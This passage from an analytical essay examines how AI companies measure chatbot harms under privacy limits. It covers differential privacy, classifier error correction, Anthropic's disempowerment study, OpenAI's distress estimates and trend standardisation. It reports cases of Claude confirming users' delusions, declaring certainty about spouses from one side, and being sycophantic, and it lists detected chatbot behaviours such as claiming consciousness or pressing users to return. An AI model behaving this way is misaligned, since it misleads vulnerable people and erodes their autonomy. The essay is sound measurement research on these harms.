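The last model receives only differentially private results, not conversations, so any text it writes is also differentially private. The ε for the whole pipeline is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords.

The researchers tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared the results with those from a simplified copy of Clio that had no formal privacy protection. Topic coverage is the share of the copy's topics that also appeared in Urania's output.

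| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no limit | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one. As ε shrinks, the private clustering algorithm finds fewer usable centres and places some centres where there are no conversations. Moving from the very low setting to the low one removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which kinds from their evaluation.

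Even the high setting, at which Urania lost more than nine tenths of the topics, gives a fairly loose privacy bound. Its ε totals 4, including 1 for cluster sizes, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 55. The private method for building the keyword list adds a further 1 to ε.

In another result, which seems to conflict with this, a model comparing descriptions from the two pipelines preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But the comparison started from randomly drawn conversations, most of which presumably concern common topics, so losing rare topics would barely affect the result. When a model scored each description on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5, both pipelines averaged below 1.4.

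Google has since described Urania as one of its tools for studying usage, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a paper on image generation and editing. *SHIP* (2026) also uses Urania as a baseline in its comparison of several methods with strict guarantees of this kind. Better algorithms may recover some of the lost topics, but any method that satisfies the definition must limit each conversation's influence, and a very small cluster consists of only a few conversations.

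### What the protections cost in a simple case

Suppose a million conversations include 50 in which a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. Each of the 50 comes from a different person, and they are spread evenly over five topics, such as sleep, pregnancy and diabetes. Suppose also, generously, that k-means gives each group of ten its own cluster.

If the minimum is 25 accounts per cluster, the analyst sees none of the five clusters. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small to publish, so a few of these conversations might still appear in a mixed cluster, but that cluster's description probably wouldn't mention medicine.

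A larger sample helps because the minimum is a fixed number, not a percentage. With 2.5 million conversations, each topic would contain 25 cases on average, and the run would cost roughly $1,200 at Clio's published rate of about $0.0005 per conversation. If Anthropic raised the minimum to 100 accounts, the analyst would need 10 million conversations, for about $4,900. A large provider can afford this, but an outside researcher with a fixed sample of 250,000 conversations can't enlarge it. The larger sample also helps only if the clusters remain fine enough to keep the five groups separate.

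Suppose the analyst instead publishes a differentially private count of harmful conversations for each of 1,000 topics, with ε = 0.1, and investigates every topic whose noisy count reaches 25. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14, which is larger than the true count of 10 in each affected topic.

| True number of harmful conversations | Chance that the noisy count reaches 25 |
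| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 11.2% |
| 50 | 95.9% |

About 41 of the 995 topics with no harmful conversations would reach the cut-off of 25 by chance, giving the analyst that many false leads. On average, fewer than one of the five affected topics would reach it, so the analyst might have no true lead. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of the affected topics but add many more false leads.

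In the last row of the table, the analyst counts all 50 together. The error of about 14 leaves that total still usable, and for a marker that appears in 2% of a million conversations, the noise is negligible. Privacy protection is therefore a much smaller obstacle to measuring a harm already defined than to discovering one that nobody has thought of.

### Harms that build up over weeks

Neither Clio's research runs nor Urania tracks individual users across conversations. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot 30 times in six weeks. In the first week he mentions skipping a dinner with friends, and the chatbot sympathises. By the sixth week he talks to it every evening and has stopped seeing anyone. A reader might find nothing wrong with any single conversation, because the worrying part is the change across them.

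Random sampling breaks up his history even before any privacy rule applies. If an analyst samples 1% of conversations, the sample has a 74% chance of containing none of his 30, a 22% chance of containing exactly one, and less than a 4% chance of containing two or more. To see his decline, the analyst would have to sample people instead of conversations and keep all of each person's conversations.

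Totals can also conceal such changes. Suppose half of a chatbot's users become more dependent on it, and the share of their conversations showing a marker of dependence rises from 2% to 4%. The other half become less dependent, and their share falls from 4% to 2%. If both halves hold the same number of conversations, the overall figure stays at 3%.

Companies have a good reason not to link conversations. One chat might mention a town, another a job and a third an illness, and together they could identify a person even if no single chat would. Anthropic draws a separate random sample for each study, which it considers a protection against combining results across studies. It would reassess the risks if it began to support research that follows users over time.

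Differential privacy also requires more noise to protect a user's whole history than to protect a single conversation. *Urania* protects each conversation separately and leaves protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. If one user can contribute up to 20 conversations to a count, protecting that user with ε = 0.1 requires 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 280, which would hide the 50 harmful conversations.

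Counting people instead of conversations would avoid most of this loss in detection. A company could link the records internally and publish only the number of users who became markedly more dependent over six weeks. Each person would change that number by at most 1, so the noise would be as small as before. The company would still have to assemble and analyse individual histories, as OpenAI did when it linked automated labels to user identifiers in its research on emotional use of ChatGPT. Whether it should depends partly on users' consent.

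### Consent, groups and surveillance

Anthropic's legal basis for this research is a privacy policy that allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised data. Accepting such a policy is a weak form of consent. The woman who asked about her partner probably doesn't know that a model may summarise her question for a study. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that some users may find Clio invasive, but reply that Anthropic has described the system publicly, shares socially useful findings, and changed parts of the design after consulting civil society organisations. These steps address concerns about secrecy but don't give individual users a choice.

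Mehta recommends letting people opt out of aggregate usage analysis. That would respect their wishes but weaken detection somewhat, since people with the most sensitive conversations may be the most likely to opt out. Publishing results carries a similar risk. Mehta warns that people may stop asking chatbots about subjects such as domestic violence or immigration if they fear that their questions will appear in published summaries.

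A finding can also harm a community without identifying any of its members, which is a problem of group privacy. Clio, for example, found that Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than those in other languages to discuss care for the elderly. A similar comparison on a stigmatised subject could affect how people see everyone who speaks a language. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits the influence of any one record and leaves large patterns intact.

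Anthropic treats disclosures about small, identifiable groups, such as a sensitive fact about the members of one local congregation, as privacy violations. It does not treat patterns among large anonymous populations as violations, because finding them is the purpose of the research. It leaves concerns about these patterns to the design and approval of each study. This distinction is defensible, but the protection of larger groups then depends on the judgement of the people who approve the studies.

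The surveillance objection is hardest to answer for Clio's safety runs, because staff can trace their results to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, these runs drop both the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. Anthropic discloses the difference to users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. But safety and research runs are not wholly separate, since Anthropic passes aggregated data about violations found in research runs to its Safeguards team.

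Besides restricting access to these results and having people review the cases, Anthropic limits how much data it collects and how long it keeps it. These rules are sensible, but they constrain only what the company chooses to do, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it follows them. The Imperial College audit does not help, because it covered published research data rather than Anthropic's internal use. Urania's guarantee would not help either, because it applies to published descriptions and not to the stored conversations.

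The safety runs also show what the size limits can hide. Without a minimum of 25 accounts, all five groups of ten in the medicine example could appear on the analyst's screen, and authorised staff could read the conversations to find out what had happened. But Anthropic justifies the weaker protections by the need to catch people who abuse its systems. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of taking their medicine hasn't abused the system, and would have more reason than most to object to a stranger reading the conversation.

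## Estimating how common a known problem is

Once a harm is defined, an analyst can count the conversations that show signs of it. The noise added to protect users' privacy hardly changes the total, but classifier errors affect it far more. If one conversation in a thousand shows a marker of the harm, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces about as many false cases as true ones.

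### From a definition to a rate

Counting a known problem requires a definition that a model can apply. To develop theirs, Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise anything relevant to human empowerment in conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They then clustered the summaries and combined the results with their own reasoning. To settle borderline cases, a researcher rated examples invented by Claude as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" until the boundaries seemed clear.

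This produced a long written instruction for each marker. The one for reality distortion potential (how likely a response is to give someone false beliefs about the world) tells the grading model to treat confident validation as worse than hedged validation, and to be stricter when health, safety or large sums of money are at stake. It excludes role-play that the user knows to be role-play, but includes confident claims about what another person thinks or feels, because these are factual claims the chatbot cannot check.

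Under these rules, a single reply telling the woman that her partner's behaviour does sound like gaslighting would probably rate as mild. If the chatbot spent fifty exchanges diagnosing him, the rating would probably rise to moderate. One of the study's moderate clusters consists of such conversations, in which Claude said it was "100% certain" about spouses after hearing only one side. The severe level is mainly for confirmed delusions and fabricated information. A headline figure for severe cases would therefore exclude her conversation, and a figure that included mild cases would be many times larger.

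The share of conversations that the classifier flags equals the prevalence only if the classifier makes no mistakes, or if it wrongly flags as many conversations as it misses.

### Correcting for classifier error

Sensitivity, Se, is the share of true cases that a classifier flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is p, the flagged share F consists of true cases that the classifier caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

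F = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Sharma and colleagues report severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations. If that is the true prevalence, a million conversations contain 760 true cases. A hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 684 of them, along with 999 of the other 999,240 conversations. The flagged share would be about 0.17%, more than twice the true prevalence, and only about 41% of the flags would be correct. Putting the unrounded share (0.1683%) into the formula returns 0.076%.

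A classifier with 99.9% specificity can still produce more false positives than true positives if the problem it detects is rare. OpenAI compares its own estimates to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if a disease affects one person in 10,000.

The correction works only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the flagged share is still 0.1683% and the analyst is slightly wrong about the specificity:

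| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| 99.95% | 0.132% |
| 99.90% | 0.076% |
| 99.85% | 0.020% |
| 99.80% | −0.035% |

Changing the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points nearly doubles the estimate or removes most of it, and the estimate in the last row is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.076% to 0.085%.

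Measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points would require labeling about 15,000 harmless conversations by hand. Even showing that specificity is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single false flag. These would have to be ordinary conversations from the traffic being studied, which privacy rules discourage people from reading.

Reading only the flagged conversations takes much less work. In the example, a reviewer who read 500 of them would know the share of correct flags to within about four percentage points. Multiplying that share by the fraction of all conversations that were flagged, then dividing by the sensitivity, gives the prevalence without requiring the specificity.

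But sensitivity is then hard to estimate, because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged conversations. Here there are 76 among roughly 998,000, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.2 on average. Researchers usually test the classifier on a collection deliberately stocked with cases instead. This gives them enough positives, but the classifier may perform differently on a million ordinary conversations.

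### Why long conversations get flagged more often

Many classifiers read one message at a time, and an analyst then counts a conversation if any of its messages is flagged. Suppose such a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of n messages is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This comes to 1% for a conversation of two messages, 9.5% for twenty and 39% for a hundred. An analyst who did not know about this length bias would conclude that long conversations are dangerous. Counting people instead of conversations creates a similar bias for heavy users.

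Long conversations also give a real harm more chances to occur, so simply adjusting for length would be wrong. One check is where in the conversation the flags fall. Random errors at a constant rate should be as common in the tenth message as in the ninetieth, whereas a chatbot that gradually gives in to its user should produce more flags towards the end. The check is imperfect because errors may not be random. A classifier that misclassifies fiction will do so throughout a long story, which puts many false flags into a few conversations.

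Sharma and colleagues have the model grade each conversation as a whole, so flags don't automatically accumulate with each message. They also tell it to consider how frequently the problem occurs. Under these instructions, one instance every five to ten messages is clearly a pattern, while one in twenty or more usually isn't, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are high. The model may still be more likely to find something to object to in two hundred exchanges than in four, and the published validation does not report accuracy by conversation length.

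### The disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues (ICML 2026 poster) call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really believe that. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

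By this definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS still gets where they want to go. Deferring to an adviser isn't disempowering either, as long as the advice is accurate and serves what the person cares about.

The main reason for measuring the potential for disempowerment is that a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so nobody can tell from it whether an action went against them. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the patient's access to prescription drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so every appointment carries a potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that control.

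The study defines three markers. Reality distortion potential is present when the chatbot could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgment distortion potential when the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, and action distortion potential when the user hands over value-laden decisions or tasks. Retellings can easily lose the distinction between potential and outcome. The study found a severe potential for reality distortion in one in 1,300 conversations, for example, but Futurism reported that this many "led to reality distortion".

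The sample was 1,499,397 randomly selected conversations on consumer Claude.ai accounts from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one on the three markers and on four amplifying factors, conditions that might make disempowerment more likely.

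| Marker | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that the distortion happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | about 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | about 0.53% | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | about 0.88% | 0.018% |

The ratios in the severe column come from Anthropic's published summary, which also puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each marker. The middle column shows the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues clustered at those levels, divided by the sample size.

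Action distortion is the rarest of the three kinds of disempowerment when only severe cases are counted, but the most common when moderate cases are included. A likely reason is how the levels are defined. Severe action distortion requires a user to hand over many decisions across several areas of life, while moderate action distortion requires only a habit of asking what to do about something significant. Which kind of disempowerment appears to be the biggest problem therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

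### How far to trust the grades

One person checked the grading by rating 50 English-language conversations from user feedback, a sample that deliberately included more severe cases. Rating each conversation on seven scales produced 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly on 260 of them (74%), was one level off on 77, and was two or three levels off on the remaining 13.

This is decent agreement for such a difficult judgement, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure how often the model rates an ordinary conversation as severe, and the correction depends on that rate. The rate must be low, though, because the model rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion. Even if all of those ratings were wrong, its specificity would be about 99.92%. If its sensitivity were 90%, the true rate of severe reality distortion could be anywhere from zero to 0.084%.

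The true rate of severe reality distortion potential is not plausibly zero, because some of the severe clusters describe Claude telling people, over dozens of exchanges, that intelligence agencies or criminal networks really were stalking them. But rating errors could still change the figure noticeably. Most errors are one level in size, so most conversations wrongly rated severe were probably moderate. The sample contains roughly 6,000 moderate and 1,100 severe cases. If the model had rated 5% of the truly moderate conversations as severe, about 300 of the 1,100 would be mistakes.

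The screening step leads to some undercounting. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the small model discarded 11.7% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three markers. If it discarded the same share from the main sample, correcting for this would raise the estimated rate of moderate or severe reality distortion potential from about 0.48% to 0.54%, a small change.

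The published clusters also include some conversations that the classifiers flagged by mistake. About 50 conversations counted as moderate action distortion were requests for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, to be written so that AI detectors would miss them. These users seem to have got what they asked for, and anyone misled would have been their readers. The classifier for authority projection was meant to find users who treat Claude as a superior, but the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations in its clusters was users requiring Claude to call them "Master". In one cluster, 15 to 20 conversations had comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in Claude's replies.

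Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers sometimes make mistakes and say the rates should not be read as precise. The rates are most useful as orders of magnitude. Severe potential probably occurs in less than one conversation in a thousand, and moderate potential several times as often.

### Where the markers concentrate

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe level of at least one marker, compared with about 5% for society and culture and about 5% for healthcare and wellness. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic.

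An overall rate depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for. If half of another chatbot's conversations were about relationships, and 8% of those showed a marker, relationship conversations alone would bring its overall rate to 4%, even if its model behaved exactly like Claude. Classifier error may also explain part of the difference between subjects, because harmless advice about a marriage is much easier to mistake for a marker than harmless advice about a database.

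The four amplifying factors are vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and authority projection. Severe vulnerability was the most common severe factor, appearing in about one in 300 conversations. As each factor became more severe, the markers generally became more frequent, and so did signs that a distortion had actually happened. Those signs were most strongly associated with authority projection and attachment.

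Vulnerability and distortion are associated in the data, but this does not show that vulnerable people are more easily led astray. The same model graded both from the same transcript, so its rating of one may have influenced its rating of the other. Long, emotional conversations also contain more evidence of both than short ones. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the factors are worth monitoring as signs of higher risk, which the results support.

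### Are the rates of actual distortion lower bounds?

When a conversation had at least moderate potential for distortion, Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred. It found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of the whole sample (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720 conversations, and signs of action distortion in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), or about 270. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Others immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

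Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, since people who were misled may not realise it or may never say so. Most users in the reality distortion cases kept their distorted beliefs, and users rated such conversations more favourably than average, so many cases probably left no sign in the transcript.

However, a count is a lower bound only if the classifiers miss more real cases than they wrongly include, and the number of false positives is largely unmeasured. Because real cases are so rare, the researchers adjusted these classifiers until their output matched the researchers' own judgement on "a handful of positive examples". They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many false hits when they searched the feedback data for those examples. That probably rules out a very high false positive rate, but even a low rate would be enough to matter.

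If the classifier for actual action distortion ran on the roughly 13,200 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential and wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would produce about 260 false positives, nearly as many as the 270 hits reported. For reality distortion, a 5% false-positive rate among 7,200 conversations would account for almost half of the 720 hits. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so they do not reflect these classification errors.

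A 2% rate of such errors would be somewhat surprising for action distortion, because the rules are strict. The user must say both that they did something because of Claude and that they regret it or that it wasn't their own judgement. Most of this is plainly visible in the text, and the model is instructed to answer "unknown" when in doubt. The definition also covers people who regret relying on Claude at all, so not everyone among the 270 acted on bad advice.

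The reality distortion figure is less reliable. Its definition requires that the user's belief be false or unfounded, which the model often can't determine. If the woman wrote back that she was now convinced her partner was gaslighting her, the correct label would depend on whether he was. The definition also includes people who say the chatbot confirmed something they had long suspected, some of whom would have been just as sure without it.

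A conversation counts as a case of value judgment distortion only if the user adopts a moral view from Claude and then disowns it in the same conversation, blaming Claude's influence. The absence of such cases mainly reflects how rarely people do all of this in one conversation.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates cover a much larger group of users and describe the users' state more than the model's behaviour. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

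One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding the groups together would count some people twice. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates, but expects that they may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. If it reported 0.05% for psychosis or mania next year, the change could be due entirely to a new definition.

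The post explains that OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its classifiers. False positives particularly affect the estimated shares of users, because each user sends many messages. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which is about 23 a week for each of 800 million users. If one flagged message were enough to count a person, a classifier that wrongly flagged only 3 in 100,000 harmless messages would wrongly count about 0.07% of users each week, which equals the estimate for psychosis and mania.

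The same errors would make up less than a third of the flagged messages, which are 0.01% of all messages. The errors affect the two measures so differently because a person in a real crisis tends to send many messages that deserve a flag, while false flags fall on people more or less at random, usually one each. A classifier can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags even when most of the messages it flags are correctly flagged. OpenAI's number could still be right, since the company may review conversations further before it counts a user.

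Some coverage also misdescribed what the numbers measure. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". The estimate counts people whose messages show possible signs of an emergency, whether or not they asked for help. It would not include someone who calmly asked ChatGPT how to find a therapist.

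OpenAI's prevalence estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. As OpenAI notes, emotional distress exists in every society, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will encounter a great deal of it. The company can control how the model responds. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for mental health conversations and for those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not give the original rates in its post. A 65% reduction could mean that the failure rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

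In OpenAI's pre-release tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated model complied with the guidelines 92% of the time and the previous one 27%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the 8% failure rate by 560,000 people would therefore be a mistake.

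Clinicians rating whether responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two experts would therefore produce somewhat different failure rates from the same responses, even before any classifier errors.

### Counting what the chatbot does

Judging someone's mental state from a few messages is hard, and doing it for millions of people is intrusive. The eight markers that Akpinar and colleagues use avoid this, because they concern only the chatbot's replies, which are also the part of the conversation that a developer can change most directly. Four are claims that a chatbot might make about itself:

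- that it is conscious
- that it has lived a human life
- that it has a body
- that it has emotions

The other four concern the relationship with the user:

- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human company, or as a substitute for it
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

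The researchers fixed the definitions before building any detectors. Because labelled real examples are scarce, they had a model write prompts likely to provoke each behaviour and collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots. A language model then judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, even though the prompts were designed to provoke these behaviours. One person then labelled a selection of 644 replies and agreed with the model on 92.4% of the labels.

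Having a large model judge every reply is expensive, and almost all replies are harmless, so the researchers built a cascade. A simple statistical model first uses an embedding of each reply to pick out any that might show a behaviour. Its threshold is set low enough to keep at least 90% of real cases in the tuning data. The large model then judges only those replies, and the cascade flags the ones it confirms. The table shows how the cascade performed on replies the researchers had held back. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

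| Detector | Precision | Recall | Judge calls saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Large model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

Requiring two models to agree removes some false flags but also misses a few real cases, which is worthwhile when cases are rare. On WildChat, a public collection of mostly everyday conversations, the cascade avoided about 97% of the calls to the large model.

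The precision of 0.86 does not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers chose test replies to include many positives. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 test replies showed a behaviour. With these scores, the cascade would catch 228 of them and wrongly flag about 37 of the other 700, a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. At that rate, it would flag at least 5% of ordinary replies for that one behaviour. On WildChat it flagged no behaviour in more than 0.2% of replies, so its false-positive rate there must be far lower, presumably because ordinary replies are much easier to rule out than replies to prompts designed to provoke trouble. Using the test figures in the correction formula for WildChat would therefore give a negative prevalence.

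The overall results for WildChat are also puzzling. Akpinar and colleagues report that, of 10,066 replies, the cascade flagged 1.5% for at least one behaviour, the simple model 3.2%, and the large model 0.4%. Since the cascade flags only replies that the large model also flagged, it should not flag nearly four times as many as the large model. The large model's answers vary a little between runs, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. The rates for the eight separate behaviours are at most 0.2% each, so they could add up to 1.5% only if almost all were close to that maximum and very few replies were flagged for more than one behaviour. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 1.5% is not a safe estimate of how common these behaviours are.

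The figures for DelusionEval, the conversations from the study of delusion-linked chatbot use, are more consistent. The cascade flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies, the large model alone 21.5%, and the simple model 37.8%. When a person checked the flags on a smaller public set from the same project, 96.6% of the cascade's were correct, compared with 65.6% of the simple model's. The 6,237 replies came from only 705 conversations, and flagged replies tend to follow one another, so the 14.9% is less certain than it would be if the replies were independent.

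Estimates can depend heavily on the definition, as in a third dataset, made up of excerpts that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted on Reddit. The large model found claims to have a body in 26.7% of the chatbot's replies. About three quarters of those replies contained actions written between asterisks, as in role-play, and some described physical contact such as a hug. Readers might disagree about whether the chatbot was claiming a body or writing a story with the user. The simple model, which had little training material of this kind because the researchers had excluded role-play, flagged far fewer replies.

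The high rate in the delusion conversations could arise because these behaviours contribute to delusions, because people who already hold such beliefs steer a chatbot into claiming to be conscious, or both. Akpinar and colleagues do not claim to have settled this, and write that the most important next step is to link the chatbot's behaviour over time to independent evidence of how users fare.

They also chose the eight behaviours partly because a detector can recognise them from a single reply. That requirement excludes many of the diffuse harms that are hardest to see. The woman's chatbot told her she was right to trust her instincts. It did not claim to have feelings or promise to take her side in future, so none of the eight detectors should flag its reply.

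## Telling a real change from a change in who is using the system

To learn whether a chatbot is becoming more harmful, an analyst has to measure the rate of a marker of harm at least twice and then explain any difference. The rate may differ because the model changed, or because of a change in who uses it, what they discuss or how much they are willing to tell it.

Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they looked for a trend. Their main figures cover one week in December 2025, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, though it keeps those that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for longer. The researchers therefore sampled 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 42,857 for each full month, and graded them all with the same instructions.

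### The rise in the feedback data

All three kinds of disempowerment potential became more common, most steeply after May 2025. By November, about 5% of the rated conversations showed mild potential for reality distortion. About 4% showed moderate vulnerability, the amplifying factor that rose most. Signs that someone's beliefs had actually become distorted reached about 1% in August and then partly fell back. People choose which conversations to rate, so these levels can't be compared with the December figures, and only the direction of change is informative.

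The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at once. But a gradual climb doesn't rule out the new models as a cause. As Sharma and colleagues also note, a new model can change who uses Claude, how users behave and who gives feedback, and such effects would take time to build up.

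Another possible explanation is a shift in the subjects people discussed, but it can't account for the whole increase. The six subjects with the highest rates, including mental health and personal relationships, each made up a growing share of the feedback, while software development's share shrank. But the rates also rose within those six subjects.

The growth in vulnerability is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that users' lives were steadily getting worse. People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to give feedback. Better models could shift feedback towards vulnerable people without any change in who uses Claude. If Claude writes broken code less often, fewer people click thumbs-down over broken code, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

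Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% of all ratings in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Even if the markers appeared only in conversations with a thumbs-up, that shift alone would have raised their overall rate by only about a tenth (83.6/75.7 = 1.10). A larger rise must have another cause, which could still be a change in which people give feedback.

### How a changed mix imitates harm

A change in subject can raise a rate considerably even when the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. In this example, a marker appears in 8% of relationship conversations and 0.5% of all others, and relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total:

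Before: 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.875%

After: 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.25%

The overall rate has risen by 43%, but someone who asks about a relationship is no more likely than before to get a harmful answer.

Rates differ enough between subjects that a change in the mix of conversations can shift the overall rate. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in relationship conversations, which made up 12% of the total, so it was about 6.8% in all the others. If the relationship share doubled to 24%, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11% with no change in the model.

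Standardisation removes this effect. The analyst calculates a rate for each subject in each period, then combines the rates using one fixed set of shares:

R = Σ w_g · r_g

Here r_g is the rate in group g and w_g is that group's fixed share. In the first example, using the old shares for both periods gives 0.875% each time, so the apparent rise disappears.

If the rate in relationship conversations had also risen from 8% to 10%, the unadjusted overall rate would have risen from 0.875% to 1.45%. With the old shares, the standardised rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.875% to 0.975%. With the new shares, it rises by 0.2 points, from 1.25% to 1.45%. Both sets of shares are legitimate, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the result and report which they used.

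Standardisation adjusts only for the groups that the analyst has defined. The heading "relationships" covers both requests for anniversary gift ideas and the woman's question about gaslighting. If questions like hers replace questions about gifts, the group's rate will rise even though the model responds to each kind of question as before. Such shifts could explain part of the within-subject rises that Sharma and colleagues found.

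Adjusting for changes in the mix of conversation topics can also hide a real harm. If people bring a chatbot more of their marital problems because it readily agrees with them, the growing share of relationship conversations is one of the model's effects, and the adjustment removes it from the estimate. The unadjusted rate is still the right one for estimating how many conversations are affected, whatever the reason.

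### Keeping the classifier fixed

A company that improves its classifier will probably see a jump in detected harm at the same time. It can avoid this by running one fixed version on both old and new conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with their grading instructions. This requires keeping the old conversations, so the short retention periods that protect users also limit how far back a trend can be measured.

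A classifier's errors can change even if the classifier is frozen. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) shows that an analyst still has to assume that something about the classifier's performance is stable, and that different assumptions give different answers. The analyst can assume either that sensitivity and specificity stay the same or that a given score means the same thing in both periods, so that if half of the flagged conversations were true cases before, half are now.

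Suppose a marker has a true prevalence of 1%, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.89% of conversations. Some months later, the classifier flags 3.78%, twice the earlier share.

| What the analyst assumes is stable | Estimated prevalence before | Estimated prevalence after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1% | 3.1% |
| The share of true cases among flagged and unflagged conversations | 1% | 1.9% |

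The same doubling of flags therefore implies that the problem has tripled under the first assumption, but not quite doubled under the second. Wu and Resnick explain that the first assumption magnifies any change in the classifier's output, and can push an estimate to 0% or 100%, while the second shrinks the change. The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

Which assumption is more reasonable depends on how the data arise. Wu and Resnick's example for the first is a product review, where the buyer already has an opinion and then puts it into words. A user in a mental health crisis who writes to a chatbot fits this pattern fairly well. Their example for the second is whether other readers find a review helpful, which those readers judge from the text. Judging whether a reply could distort someone's beliefs looks more like this case. But the second assumption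 can fail even here, because two quite different texts can receive the same score, and one of them may become more common.

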